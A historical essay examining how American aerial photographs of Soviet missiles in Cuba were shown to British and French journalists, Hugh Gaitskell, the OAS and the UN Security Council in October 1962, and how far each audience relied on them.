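### Newspapers and the opposition in London

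On Tuesday morning the British newspapers were "almost universally skeptical" about the missiles, Cooper wrote in an annex to his report. They questioned Kennedy's motives, mentioning the coming American elections, and the CIA's competence, mentioning past failures of American intelligence over Cuba. Cooper does not name the failures, but the Bay of Pigs invasion had taken place only eighteen months earlier. The reputation that had been enough for Macmillan and de Gaulle did not persuade the newspapers.

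Macmillan's private secretary, Philip de Zulueta, had anticipated this. On Monday he followed Cooper out of the meeting with the prime minister and told him that the evidence had to be as convincing as possible to the British public, implying that the government would otherwise find it difficult to give Kennedy strong support. Acheson later heard that Macmillan had wanted the photographs in the papers at once because nobody would believe the story without them. Acheson compared this unfavourably with de Gaulle's indifference to what others believed. Cooper, who was there for the first part of the meeting, attributes the worry only to de Zulueta, but Macmillan may have said something similar after Cooper left. That would be consistent with his glance at the pictures, since he could take Kennedy's word himself and still have to persuade a Parliament that did not.

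Cooper spent much of Tuesday arranging the release of the photographs. The Defense Department had held a press conference in Washington after Kennedy's speech, but the London embassy was not sure whether reporters there had received the pictures or only seen them. At about noon, the embassy's public affairs officer and its second most senior diplomat urged Cooper to give British journalists an authoritative account. They also wanted him to show the pictures on a special BBC programme that night. Cooper refused to appear on television, but he asked CIA headquarters to let the BBC use the photographs. Headquarters agreed because Bruce had made an urgent request. It told Cooper to remove the place names, describe the sites as typical, and not reveal how many there were.

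At five o'clock the embassy gathered reporters from all the daily newspapers, the BBC and the commercial broadcaster ITV. Embassy officials introduced Cooper as a Defense Department consultant and told the reporters not to attribute anything to him. He went through the photographs and explained the build-up. The questions were friendly, and after about an hour Cooper felt the journalists were "genuinely convinced".

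Headquarters had given permission to show the photographs on television. Cooper and the embassy officials reasoned that if viewers were going to see them anyway, the newspapers might as well print them, so he released edited copies for Wednesday's editions. He told headquarters only afterwards, later that evening, and explained himself by telephone to a White House official after midnight. Both channels broadcast major programmes on the crisis that night, and the BBC illustrated a speech by the foreign secretary, Lord Home, with the photographs Cooper had supplied. The London embassy seems to have decided on its own to release the photographs to the British press, going somewhat further than Washington had authorised.

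A better-known account credits Ormsby-Gore. In *The Missile Crisis* (1966), the journalist Elie Abel describes him dining at the White House on Tuesday evening, worried about the British press, and looking through the photographs with Kennedy for the ones most likely to persuade a layman. Abel writes that Ormsby-Gore's plea, added to a direct appeal from Bruce, helped Kennedy decide to publish the pictures the next day. Kent quotes the passage in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* and notes that it conflicts with the dates.

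Ormsby-Gore's conversation cannot have caused the release in London. Washington was five hours behind London, so Cooper's press conference began at noon Washington time. By the time dinner began at the White House, it was around midnight or later in London, British viewers had seen the photographs, and the newspapers had their copies.

Abel's story may still contain some truth. Bruce did appeal to Washington, and his appeal secured the permission for television. On Tuesday, Washington's rules for its Paris embassy let French reporters look at some of the pictures but not copy them, so the policy then was still to show the photographs without publishing them. Kennedy might have decided on a wider release that evening, and Ormsby-Gore might have influenced him. In that case, they were discussing whether to publish photographs that were already public. The Organization of American States had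 also voted earlier that day to support the quarantine.

Cooper's other difficult audience on Tuesday was Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the Labour opposition, who according to Abel had been talking about "so-called missiles". Cooper spent an hour and a half that evening with Gaitskell and his deputy, George Brown. Gaitskell had suspected Kennedy of confusing the issue by treating anti-aircraft missiles as offensive weapons, a reasonable suspicion given what Kennedy had announced on 4 September. Cooper's account and the photographs persuaded Gaitskell that the Soviet Union had also brought in missiles that could reach American cities. Cooper thought him "visibly shaken".

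The photographs had established what was in Cuba, but Gaitskell did not drop his other objection. He compared the missiles there with the American ones in Turkey and dismissed most of the usual arguments for treating them differently. He was impressed, however, that missiles fired from Cuba would come in outside the coverage of the American early-warning radars, and he accepted that this changed the balance between the two sides. Brown asked whether the United States had fewer missiles in Turkey than the Soviet Union had in Cuba, and whether the Russians would get early warning of a launch from Turkey. Cooper did not know and promised to find out.

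Cooper also tried to keep new evidence from reviving the old suspicion. Prime Minister Macmillan's speech to Parliament on Thursday was going to describe a larger Soviet force than Cooper had described on Tuesday. Cooper worried that Gaitskell would think this was an exaggeration, so he sent word through Brown that Macmillan had more recent information. Cooper had helped edit the speech, making the evidence as strong as he could without using anything still secret.

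### Fontaine and Castro's complaint

André Fontaine, a leading writer at the French newspaper Le Monde, had the most carefully recorded change of mind. On Tuesday afternoon the paper carried his unsigned front-page column on Kennedy's speech. He wrote that one would like to be sure the information was accurate, and that "the American intelligence services sometimes make mistakes", but he did not accuse anyone of forgery.

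The American embassy's press officer knew Fontaine and asked Kent to see him. Kent met Fontaine on Wednesday afternoon, posing as a civilian from the Defense Department. He began by admitting that neither of them had the expertise to tell that the landscape was Cuban or that some of the weapons were what he said they were. He offered to stop there if Fontaine expected the pictures to be faked. According to Kent's memorandum, which the State Department later published, Fontaine said he was prepared to believe him because Castro had complained in a speech the day before that American aircraft were violating Cuban airspace. Fontaine took this complaint as good enough evidence that the Americans had been photographing the island.

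When Castro accused the United States of breaking the law, he confirmed that its aircraft had flown over Cuba. He had no wish to help Washington, and unlike the exile council's 1961 announcement about the defecting pilots, his complaint was made without American involvement.

Kent had asked Fontaine to take on trust that the place was Cuba and that the objects were missiles. Castro's complaint made the first much more likely, but American aircraft could have flown over Cuba every day without photographing any missiles. Fontaine still had to rely on the interpreters' judgement, as Kent relayed it, about what the objects were. The only question Kent remembered him asking about the pictures was how high the aircraft had been flying. Kent told him that was secret, although de Gaulle had been given an answer on Monday.

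In the issue dated 26 October, which appeared a day earlier, Fontaine "grudgingly acknowledged", in Kent's words, that the missiles were in Cuba. He mentioned Castro's complaint again and added that the British government and British journalists believed the photographs. Castro's complaint came from a source independent of Washington. The British belief showed that other people found the Americans convincing, but it was weaker evidence than it looks because little of it had an independent source. Macmillan had accepted Kennedy's word, and the journalists had heard the case from Cooper, though the Air Ministry's officers had at least looked closely at the pictures.

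### What newspaper readers could see

Kent had prepared the pictures for the French press on Tuesday. He was allowed to use only about half of the set, and reporters could study the pictures inside the embassy but not reproduce them. He cut off the headings, removed the small location map of Cuba from each photograph, and blotted out place names and numbers. Cecil Lyon, who was running the embassy, disliked the idea and worried about how de Gaulle would react when things Acheson had told him in the utmost secrecy became public within 36 hours.

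On Wednesday morning Kent opened the Paris edition of the New York Herald Tribune over breakfast and found one of the photographs across the front page. At the embassy he learned that the whole set had gone to the British press. A Paris newspaper had printed a picture that Kent had not been allowed to show to French reporters. Forty minutes before the embassy's press conference, he got permission from Washington to release copies. Lyon reluctantly agreed to release four. There was no time to copy them properly, so an embassy employee taped the prints to the floor and photographed them with a hand-held camera by the light from a window.

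The photographs came out very poorly on French television. Kent joked in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* that even France's best photo interpreter might not have known which way the camera was pointing. British viewers saw slightly clearer pictures, though he estimated that broadcasting removed at least half the detail in the prints.

Washington removed the locations to protect its intelligence, but this meant readers could not compare the coastline or roads with a map. Only the caption indicated that a picture showed Cuba. After the first release in London, a senior British intelligence officer told American officials that journalists were muttering about forgery and doubting that the terrain was Cuban. He asked for exact locations and for a photograph of a missile, even one under canvas. Cooper, by contrast, had the impression that his press conference had convinced the reporters. He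 had been there to explain the pictures to them, and people who saw only the prints may have been less impressed.

Still, the doubts do not seem to have lasted long in print. *Portrait of the Week* (1962), in the 26 October issue of the British weekly The Spectator, joked that the CIA had been "on its best behaviour" and treated the photographed missile bases as fact. Kent, writing ten years later about an operation he had helped to carry out, cited no opinion polls from Britain or France. He wrote that nobody could ever know how many people who saw the pictures only in newspapers or on television thought they were being deceived. He was confident that there were too few to have any political effect, and that critics of the quarantine objected to its risks rather than to the evidence. Gaitskell, at least, fits that description, since he went on arguing about Turkey after he had accepted that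 the missiles were there.

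## The vote of the Organization of American States, 23 October

On the afternoon of Tuesday 23 October the OAS voted to back the quarantine, and no government opposed it. Stevenson's display in the Security Council took place two days later, so it cannot have rallied the Latin American republics, although popular accounts sometimes credit the photographs with doing so. American officials could have shown delegates some prints in private, but their instructions to embassies mention no such plan, and reports by Brazilian and Mexican diplomats suggest that governments relied mostly on what Washington told them.

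### Why Washington wanted the vote

Kennedy's advisers discussed the legality of a blockade on 19 October. Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, set out the problem in notes published by Teaching American History as *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). The UN Charter generally prohibits the use of force, except in response to an armed attack or with UN authorisation. Putting missiles in Cuba was not an armed attack. The Security Council obviously would not authorise force, and Meeker doubted that the General Assembly would recommend it.

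That left Article 52 of the UN Charter, which allows regional bodies to deal with threats to peace that are suitable for regional action. Under the Rio Treaty, a 1947 mutual defence treaty, the American republics could recommend measures, including armed force, by a two-thirds majority against any situation that might endanger the peace of America.

The weak point in the legal case was Article 53 of the UN Charter, which requires regional bodies to get the Security Council's permission for "enforcement action". Meeker thought the United States could make "a reasonably good argument" that a quarantine was not enforcement action. He did not write the argument down, but one possible argument was that the republics would only be recommending force, which any member could decline to use. In any case, he noted, the United States could prevent the Security Council from voting against it on this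 point.

Some of the others thought this unnecessary. Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, believed that self-defence was enough to justify a blockade, and Acheson denied that the United States needed anyone's approval. When Meeker said that a blockade would be legal if the OAS passed a suitable resolution, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the President's brother, replied, "That's all political; it's not legal."

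Three days later Robert Kennedy took the opposite view, saying that the blockade would be illegal without OAS support, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). Rusk would not go that far, but he thought the Rio Treaty was the best legal basis. He did not want to invoke self-defence because that might give the Soviet Union grounds for attacking Turkey. If missiles near a country's borders justified force, the same argument would apply to the American missiles in Turkey.

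The historian Renata Keller, whose book *The Fate of the Americas* (2025) covers the crisis across the hemisphere, said in an interview with Toledo (2025) that if the vote had failed, Washington would have gone ahead with the quarantine anyway but would have had to declare war. But among Kennedy's lawyers, Katzenbach called a declaration unnecessary, and Meeker thought it would weaken the American position. Keller argued more persuasively that a divided vote that still reached two-thirds would have had the same legal force, but would have shown that some of Cuba's neighbours doubted the need for a quarantine.

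### Fourteen votes

The OAS had excluded Cuba in January, so twenty governments could vote, including the United States. Washington needed a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes. Rusk had reported in January, in *Telegram From Secretary of State Rusk to the Department of State*, that the exclusion itself passed with exactly 14. Mexico, Brazil, Argentina, Chile, Ecuador and Bolivia abstained. If every government repeated its January vote, the resolution would pass with exactly the 14 votes it needed.

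Edwin Martin, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, told the meeting of 19 October that he could get 14 votes at once, and 17 or perhaps even 18 or 19 within a day. Robert Kennedy asked whether they could be perfectly sure, because a defeat or even a delay would put the President in an impossible position. Martin said he hated to guarantee anything. He could not sound out the governments beforehand without giving away the secret, so he proposed approaching the heads of state directly at the last minute.

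Martin also wanted to go to the OAS before the United Nations. In the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), he warned that the OAS would be much less useful if the UN acted first. Rusk agreed because he wanted the UN to work on getting the missiles removed and the OAS to bring the Latin American governments into joint action under the treaty.

### What the governments had in hand

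On 21 October Rusk sent instructions to American ambassadors in Latin America in the State Department's *Circular telegram 700 to all Latin American posts, October 21*. Each ambassador was to start by warning the foreign minister, or another senior official, that local communists might launch attacks of "unprecedented violence" across the hemisphere in the next few days, and to say that the United States had riot equipment ready to fly in from the Panama Canal Zone. An hour before Kennedy's speech, the ambassador was to call on the head of state with a letter from Kennedy, the text or a summary of the speech, and the American draft resolution. Washington wanted each government to tell its OAS delegate to support the draft, "very preferably" the next day.

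The instructions do not mention photographs. Nobody seems to have planned to send a CIA specialist with the pictures to every Latin American capital on one evening, perhaps because this would have been much harder than briefing a few allied leaders. The heads of state therefore had Kennedy's assurance that the evidence existed and his claim that the bases could only be meant for nuclear strikes "against the Western Hemisphere" (*Radio and Television Report to the American People*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1962).

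The OAS Council met in Washington on Tuesday morning. Vicente Sánchez Gavito, Mexico's ambassador to the organisation, described the session two days later in the Wilson Center's *Telegram from Mexican Ambassador to the Organization of American States (OAS), Washington* (1962). Rusk read a long statement on the weapons in Cuba, but Sánchez Gavito does not mention him showing any pictures. The delegates then voted on whether to act under the Rio Treaty. Eighteen voted yes, and Bolivia and Uruguay abstained because they had no instructions. The American ambassador, deLesseps Morrison, had the draft resolution read aloud and asked for a break until three o'clock so that delegates could consult their governments.

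During the day Martin told Roberto Campos, the Brazilian ambassador in Washington, that aerial photography had fully confirmed the offensive weapons, and that photographs of the missiles would "soon" be widely distributed to convince Latin American public opinion. Campos reported the conversation in *Telegram from Brazilian Embassy in Washington (Campos), 7 p.m. Tuesday* (Campos, 1962). Despite the time in the title, he must have written it before the vote, because he describes the afternoon session as just starting and says how Brazil is going to vote.

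Martin's promise suggests that the Latin American public had not yet seen the pictures, but it does not rule out a private showing to some delegates. Campos does not say whether he had seen any, and the record does not establish which delegates had. Delegates are unlikely to have seen them in a British newspaper, since the London papers did not print them until Wednesday.

*Letter dated 23 October 1962 from the Secretary-General* (Mora, 1962), which sent a copy of the OAS resolution to the United Nations, shows that the resolution referred to "incontrovertible evidence" that Cuba had let the "Sino-Soviet powers" put intermediate and medium-range missiles on its territory. This went beyond the photographs, which showed no intermediate-range missiles, and the missiles that did arrive were Soviet, not Chinese. The delegates were working from an American draft, so the phrase is better evidence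 that they trusted Washington than that they had studied the photographs.

### Brazil asks for proof before bombing

The delegates disagreed mainly over how much force to authorise. In the resolution's second paragraph, the council recommended that members take all measures they thought necessary, "individually and collectively including the use of armed force", to stop military supplies from reaching Cuba and to prevent the missiles already there from "ever becoming an active threat". A blockade could stop the supplies, but it would not remove the missiles. The clause about the missiles could be used to justify bombing the sites or invading the island.

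Campos and Ilmar Penna Marinho, Brazil's delegate to the OAS, went to the State Department to propose dividing the paragraph. The English translation of the telegram is awkward, but the proposal was evidently that every government would accept the blockade immediately, while any further measures to stop the missiles from becoming operational would have to wait until UN observers had established that the weapons were offensive. The Brazilians argued that Cuba and the Soviet Union should first have a chance to stop the work under international pressure.

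Brazil was willing to support the blockade on Washington's word, perhaps because a navy can call off a blockade if the claim turns out to be wrong, but it wanted independent verification before any bombing. Diefenbaker had suggested an international inspection the evening before, but he had not made any use of force conditional on it.

Martin refused. He said there was no time to negotiate, because Washington wanted a decision before the Security Council met at four o'clock. The American government also did not want to depend on new decisions by the UN or the OAS, since it could not predict how events would develop. He listed possibilities ranging from a voluntary halt to the work to limited bombing and invasion. He also pointed out that since the previous day neither the Russians nor the Cubans had denied that the equipment was offensive. Campos came away thinking that the Americans might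 bomb the sites if the missiles stayed, which he had not expected the day before.

In the final resolution, the OAS council only expressed the hope that the Security Council would send UN observers to Cuba "at the earliest moment". Members did not have to wait for the observers before using force.

### The count

The council voted on the resolution in parts and then as a whole. Mexico, Brazil and Bolivia abstained on "the second part", according to the Wilson Center's *Telegram from Mexican Foreign Ministry to Mexican Embassy, Rio de Janeiro* (1962). That phrase could mean the whole authorisation of force, but Campos wrote in his telegram that Penna Marinho would vote for the blockade and abstain only on the second half of the second paragraph, which dealt with the missiles already in Cuba. If Uruguay abstained on that clause too, 16 governments still supported it, two more than Washington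 needed. Martin could therefore turn the Brazilians down without losing the vote.

All three governments then voted for the resolution as a whole. The Mexican delegate added a reservation about the limits Mexico's constitution placed on its president.

Published accounts give the overall result either as 19 to 0 with one abstention or as unanimous. *Organization of American States* (1963), a summary in the journal *International Organization*, gives the first figure and explains that Uruguay's delegate abstained because he had no instructions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* adds that he changed his vote to yes the next day. The count was therefore 19 to 0 on 23 October and 20 to 0 after his change. The Mexican telegram, dated 23 October, already says that nobody abstained on the resolution as a whole, which seems to be a mistake. The text that Mora sent to the UN gives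 no figures.

News of the vote reached New York while Stevenson was making his opening speech to the Security Council. Kennedy signed the quarantine order that evening. He also wrote to Khrushchev that the OAS vote had established the basis for the quarantine.

Brazil's foreign minister, Hermes Lima, gave a narrower account of what his government had approved. The Wilson Center's *Air Letter from Mexican Embassy, Rio de Janeiro* (1962) quotes him telling a group of women and students on 24 October that Brazil had voted to keep offensive weapons out of the Americas, not to condemn the Cuban regime or authorise an invasion. His account fits Brazil's abstention on the missile clause, but is harder to reconcile with its vote for the complete text, which still contained that clause.

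### Why they voted yes

Many of the governments were already hostile to Castro. In January the ministers had passed a strong declaration against communism in the hemisphere with twenty votes, including those of the six that would not vote to exclude Cuba. They met again on 2 October, twelve days before the U-2 photographed the missiles, and agreed that Soviet intervention in Cuba called for special measures. One speaker asked for a collective defence against communist activity in Central America, where countries had too few ships to patrol their coasts, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among Foreign Ministers of the American Republics, October 2*.

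Hostility alone would not have been enough, though. Uruguay had been one of the 14 in January, and without its vote the same coalition would have had 13, so Washington needed at least one of the six governments that had abstained. It got all six, and the obvious difference since January was the missiles.

It is less clear that these governments feared the missiles would hit them. Mexico City was within range of the medium-range missiles, but Rio de Janeiro, Santiago and Buenos Aires are roughly 3,500 nautical miles or more from Havana, far beyond the reach of even the intermediate-range ones. Keller's explanation fits Brazil, Chile and Argentina better because it doesn't depend on their being within range. She told Toledo that many Latin Americans had come to worry about Soviet intervention in the region, and that the missiles gave them good evidence for it.

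Keller (2025), in *The lost history of Latin America's role in averting catastrophe*, also argues that the vote showed support for collective action rather than for American power. Her main examples are Brazil and Mexico, which had abstained on earlier sanctions against Cuba and still had diplomatic relations with Castro's government. Mexico's president, Adolfo López Mateos, wrote to his Cuban counterpart as soon as he learned of the missiles, asking him to have them withdrawn, so he evidently accepted that they were there. Venezuela, which was much less friendly to Castro, contributed aircraft, two destroyers and its only submarine to the quarantine.

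Keller is right that these governments were pursuing their own interests. The abstentions on the missile clause show that Brazil and Mexico also wanted to limit what Washington could do in the group's name. They had good reason to, since the United States had backed the Bay of Pigs invasion and was now asking for permission to use force "individually" as well as collectively.

American pressure also mattered, particularly to the speed of the vote. Governments had less than a day to decide, after the United States had warned them about communist violence and offered help against it. Martin also urged Brazil to help make the vote unanimous, telling Campos that Mexico and Chile had already agreed. Mexico then abstained on the missile clause, so Martin had at least overstated its agreement.

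The pressure did not produce lasting unity. On Wednesday Brazil, Mexico and Chile abstained on the next American motion, and Uruguay and Ecuador still had no instructions, according to a Brazilian report in the Wilson Center (1962) archive. Brazil's objections were mostly procedural. The following day an American official, Ward Allen, told the Mexicans that Washington had dropped a plan for a meeting at which governments would report what they had done to carry out the resolution. "We do not want to put countries like Mexico on the spot," he said. Sánchez Gavito, who recorded the remark in the Wilson Center's *Letter from Mexican Ambassador to the Organization of American States (OAS), Washington* (1962), took offense and replied that Mexico had no objection to as many meetings as the members wanted. Mexico did act during the crisis. Keller reports that its navy sent ten ships to patrol the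 channel between Mexico and Cuba.

Without the photographs, Kennedy would have had only refugees' and agents' reports, which his advisers thought would not have been enough. At a meeting on 22 October, they prepared a public answer on why he had not acted earlier, saying that he had needed more evidence to win 14 votes in the OAS. This was partly an excuse, since they also discussed the gap in the flights at that meeting. But it suggests that they expected Latin American governments to want better evidence than rumours.

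Most of those governments seem to have received only Kennedy's word that he had evidence. Keller mentions no photographs in her article or her interview. She found the greatest alarm in Colombia, where Bolivian diplomats in Bogotá reported that people were, in her words, "freaking out", but she connects this with the crisis as a whole. Brazil came closest to demanding proof, and it asked for inspectors rather than pictures. After the vote, its president, João Goulart, secretly tried to persuade the Cubans to let a UN commission investigate.

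## The display in the Security Council, 25 October

Stevenson put the photographs on an easel in the Security Council on Thursday 25 October. Newspapers had been printing some of them for a day, and the OAS had voted two days earlier. The Council had been debating Cuba since Tuesday afternoon, with complaints before it from the United States, Cuba and the Soviet Union. Valerian Zorin, the Soviet representative, was in the chair because the presidency rotates monthly and it was the Soviet Union's turn. In his prepared speech, Stevenson only offered to show the photographs to anyone still in doubt, but he brought them out after Zorin called them fakes.

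### What the members had said by Wednesday night

The Council had eleven members in 1962, and a resolution needed seven votes and no veto from a permanent member. The American draft called for the withdrawal of the missiles, UN observers in Cuba and talks between Washington and Moscow. Zorin had already announced that he would veto it. The UN Security Council's *One Thousand and Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962) records that France, Chile and Nationalist China, which then held the Chinese seat, supported the draft on Wednesday evening. Britain and Venezuela also supported it, according to *Telegram from Soviet delegate to the United Nations V. A. Zorin* (1962), sent to Moscow about the day's debate. Including the United States, the draft had six supporters, one fewer than it needed even without a veto.

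None of the three supporters who spoke that evening asked for more evidence. Roger Seydoux of France said there was "no reason to doubt" the American information. Daniel Schweitzer of Chile said his government had studied the events exhaustively, but he did not say what material it had studied. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, backed neither the American draft nor the Soviet one. But by Zorin's account, he regretted that the weapons in Cuba threatened its neighbours, so he evidently believed they were there. Romania was voting with Moscow, so Ghana and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) were the only remaining members whose minds a photograph might have changed.

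Alex Quaison-Sackey of Ghana came closest to asking for a display. He said his government had no information of its own about what Cuba had received, so he could only weigh the statements of the three parties. He quoted his president, Kwame Nkrumah, who had said that day that Ghana had "no means of knowing" whether there were rocket bases in Cuba. Nkrumah had added that intelligence reports on the island had misled the American government before. Quaison-Sackey concluded that anyone who called Cuba's weapons offensive must offer "proof of the most incontrovertible kind".

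Photographs of missiles could answer Nkrumah's question about the bases, but they could not settle the old dispute over the word "defensive". Quaison-Sackey also asked whether a weapon was offensive by nature or became so through use, and he doubted that anyone had proved Cuba's "offensive designs".

Mahmoud Riad of the United Arab Republic said less about the evidence. He noted that the Soviet delegation had denied supplying nuclear weapons, restated his country's opposition to their spread, and refused to condone the quarantine, which he thought contrary to international law. Zorin's cable made both speeches sound more useful to Moscow than they were. He wrote that both men had doubted the reliability of the American claims, and that Quaison-Sackey had recalled American intelligence fabricating information about Cuba. In the UN's record, Quaison-Sackey says that intelligence had misled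 the American government, not that the government had fabricated it.

Zorin had other reasons to court the two delegates. On Tuesday Zorin (1962) had told Moscow that he would press the neutral countries to defend the Soviet position, and on Wednesday he met them repeatedly to ask for a resolution demanding an end to the blockade. Their draft instead asked U Thant, the Burmese diplomat and acting Secretary-General, to confer with the parties, and asked the parties not to make matters worse in the meantime. Zorin thought the draft was weak but useful because it would still hamper the blockade. He planned to abstain if it could pass without Soviet and Romanian votes and to support it if it could not. He expected the vote on Thursday.

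Representatives of about fifty governments met for nearly three hours on Tuesday night and again on Wednesday morning, and sent three of them to ask U Thant to step in. Without waiting for a resolution, he sent Kennedy and Khrushchev identical letters proposing that for two or three weeks the Soviet Union stop sending arms to Cuba and the United States stop searching ships. When he read the letter to the Council on Wednesday evening, he added an appeal to Cuba to suspend work on "major military facilities" during negotiations.

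U Thant's proposal committed neither government to a view of the photographs, so both could accept it without agreeing about what was in Cuba. Zorin disliked it because it treated the two sides alike. He had seen the text that afternoon and told U Thant that his duty was to make the Americans lift the blockade, but U Thant did not change the text. By the time the Council met at four on Thursday, Khrushchev had accepted the proposal and Kennedy had agreed to preliminary talks, so neither side needed a vote as much as it had the day before.

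### An offer to the doubtful

Kennedy telephoned Stevenson outside the chamber shortly before the meeting and told him to keep his speech moderate. According to *Unsung Mediator*, a study of U Thant's part in the crisis, Stevenson would have preferred to denounce the Soviet Union at once. But the White House was waiting for Khrushchev's answer to U Thant and did not want to jeopardize it.

Stevenson began by welcoming the Soviet decision to keep its ships away from the quarantine line and the report that Khrushchev had accepted U Thant's proposals. He spent most of the speech explaining why the United States had acted before the Council could debate. He said the Soviet Union had worked with "speed and stealth" and would have finished the bases while the delegates talked. He also said he had never before heard that the crime was "not the burglar but the discovery of the burglar".

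He also claimed that a missile launched from Cuba could reach the chamber five minutes after firing. No delegate challenged the figure, but it was an exaggeration. San Cristóbal is about 1,170 nautical miles from New York, slightly beyond the range American analysts gave for the medium-range missile. To cover that distance in five minutes, a missile would have to average more than seven kilometres a second, close to the speed of a satellite.

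Stevenson brought up the photographs in a single passage. He suspected that "very few" delegates still doubted that the Soviet Union had built missile sites in Cuba, and he offered to show pictures to those who did. According to the English transcript, Stevenson's *UN Security Council Address on Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (1962), one reason he gave for his confidence was that neither Khrushchev, in a letter to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, nor Zorin, in Tuesday's debate, had denied the facts. This was only partly fair to Zorin. As Quaison-Sackey had reminded the Council, Zorin had officially confirmed on Tuesday that his government was not sending "offensive weapons of any kind" to Cuba. Riad took the Soviet position as a denial, but Stevenson, who knew how Moscow used the word "offensive", could reasonably say that nobody had denied that the missiles were there.

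Stevenson ended by reading Kennedy's reply to U Thant and said he had nothing to add. The Council might have adjourned without seeing the photographs if the next speakers had not brought up the evidence.

### Zorin's charge

Mario García Incháustegui of Cuba spoke next, briefly. He called Stevenson's statement a bluff, said the United States had produced no solid proof, and repeated that Cuba's weapons were purely defensive. Zorin then spoke as the Soviet representative. The UN published an English record of the meeting, the UN Security Council's *Security Council official records, 17th year* (1964), in June 1964. The Russian edition, the UN Security Council's *Совет Безопасности Официальные отчеты* (1962), has Zorin's speeches in the original Russian.

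Zorin argued from the timing of Kennedy's actions that the United States had no real evidence. Kennedy had said that he received the first hard information at nine in the morning on Tuesday 16 October, but he did not mention it when he met Gromyko two days later. Zorin asked why a president with irrefutable facts would hide them from the foreign minister of the government he was about to accuse, and answered, "Because there are no such facts." He said Washington had only *falshivki*, or fakes, from its intelligence service, which it was showing in viewing rooms and sending to the press.

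He supported this with that morning's American newspapers. Walter Lippmann, the best-known American columnist of the time, had written that Kennedy's failure to confront Gromyko with the evidence amounted to giving up diplomacy. The New York Herald Tribune pointed out that the Defense Department had kept saying until the end of the previous week that it had no information about offensive weapons in Cuba. If officials were allowed to lie, the paper asked, when had the lying begun and when had it stopped?

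The Herald Tribune's question was fair. American officials had misled their own press for several days, and a reader who learned this on Monday night had some reason to doubt the next announcement. But neither article supported Zorin's main claim. Lippmann criticised Kennedy for withholding evidence from Gromyko, which implies he thought it existed. The Herald Tribune's complaint likewise depended on the department having known about the missiles when it issued its denial. Kennedy's advisers had not yet decided what to do on 18 October, which explains his silence that day more simply than forgery does.

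Zorin ended his speech, in which he accused the United States of faking its evidence, by reading out Khrushchev's letter to U Thant, which accepted the proposal as being in the interests of peace. This removed Stevenson's main reason for restraint. Joseph Sisco, one of Stevenson's advisers, recalled in 1990 that the delegation had been waiting for this news and that it freed Stevenson to press the Soviet side hard. *Unsung Mediator* says that U Thant passed the news on. He may have done so privately, but according to the verbatim record, Stevenson mentioned the reported acceptance in his opening speech and Zorin confirmed it.

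### "Until hell freezes over"

Stevenson's answer was much sharper than his prepared speech. He told Zorin he was glad not to share Zorin's talent for "obfuscation" and "doubletalk". He said the United States had the evidence and that it was "clear and incontrovertible", nearly the words Ghana had used when asking for it the night before. According to Stevenson, Kennedy had said nothing to Gromyko because "we were assembling the evidence", and perhaps also because it was instructive to see how far a Soviet official would go in deceit.

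Stevenson then pointed out that Zorin had changed his position. On Tuesday Zorin had called the weapons defensive, but now he said that they did not exist, or that the Americans had not proved they did. Stevenson asked him whether he denied that the Soviet Union was putting medium-range and intermediate-range missiles into Cuba and building sites for them. He demanded an immediate yes or no, telling Zorin, "Don't wait for the translation."

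Zorin replied that he was not in an American courtroom and would not answer a question asked in the manner of a prosecutor. He said he would reply in due course. Stevenson said, "You are in the court of world opinion right now," and asked again. Zorin told him to continue his speech. Stevenson said, "I am prepared to wait for my answer until hell freezes over," and added that he could also show the Council the evidence immediately.

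Zorin was both the Soviet representative being questioned and the Council president who decided who spoke next. The English transcript attributes some of his replies to "Ambassador Zorin" and one to the "Security Council Chairman", as if they were two people. The Russian record attributes all of them to the president. In that record, the translator also replaced Stevenson's "until hell freezes over" with the Greek calends, a classical expression for a date that never comes. The calends were part of the Roman calendar, and the Greeks had none.

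Zorin, as president of the Council, then called on Chile. Schweitzer said that the incident had taken him by surprise and that he would rather speak after Zorin had answered. Stevenson objected that he had not finished, and Zorin let him continue. Stevenson said he doubted that anyone in the room, except possibly the Soviet representative, questioned the facts, but because of the Soviet denials he would show part of the evidence now. He asked for a moment while his staff set up an easel at the back of the room.

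The boards were ready within minutes, so the Americans had come prepared to show them. Zorin's charge determined when Stevenson did so and gave him his justification. NPIC had made the boards, and the officer who stood at the easel and pointed as Stevenson talked is generally identified as Colonel David Parker, NPIC's deputy director.

### The exhibits

Stevenson started with an area north of the village of Candelaria, near San Cristóbal. A map and a small photograph marked the place. He was showing the delegates the locations that Washington had withheld from newspaper readers in London and Paris.

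The first of three large pictures, from late August, showed what Stevenson called "only a peaceful countryside". The second, taken the previous week, showed some tents and vehicles, new side roads and an improved main road. In the third, taken 24 hours after the second, Stevenson pointed out tents for four or five hundred men, seven trailers carrying missiles with a range of 1,000 miles, and four machines for raising them to the firing position. He said the missiles were identical to ones the Soviet Union had paraded through Moscow.

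Anyone close enough to the easel could see, by comparing the earlier and later photographs, that roads, tents and some long objects had appeared on quiet farmland. The comparison was well chosen, because a person who cannot recognise a missile trailer can still notice that a field has changed. Stevenson supplied the rest, including the dates, the number of men the tents would hold, the contents of the trailers and the range of the missiles. He seems to have known that the view was poor, since he said "if you can see from where you're sitting" and told the delegates they could examine the pictures later.

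Stevenson emphasised the 24 hours between the second and third pictures. He had already said in his opening speech that one entire complex "was put up" in that time. The photographs showed only that the equipment had appeared in this field within a day. Soviet crews had brought recognisable missile equipment into the San Cristóbal area in mid-September, nearly a month earlier. The photographs could not show when the change began, because no American aircraft had photographed the area for six weeks after the August picture. No delegate asked about this gap. Asking would have led to an awkward discussion of why the U-2s had not flown there.

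The next exhibit showed another base near San Cristóbal in three successive enlargements, in which Stevenson counted six missiles on trailers and three erectors. The exhibit added little to the argument beyond a second example. Enlarging a photograph makes objects easier to see from a distance but adds no detail beyond what the film recorded.

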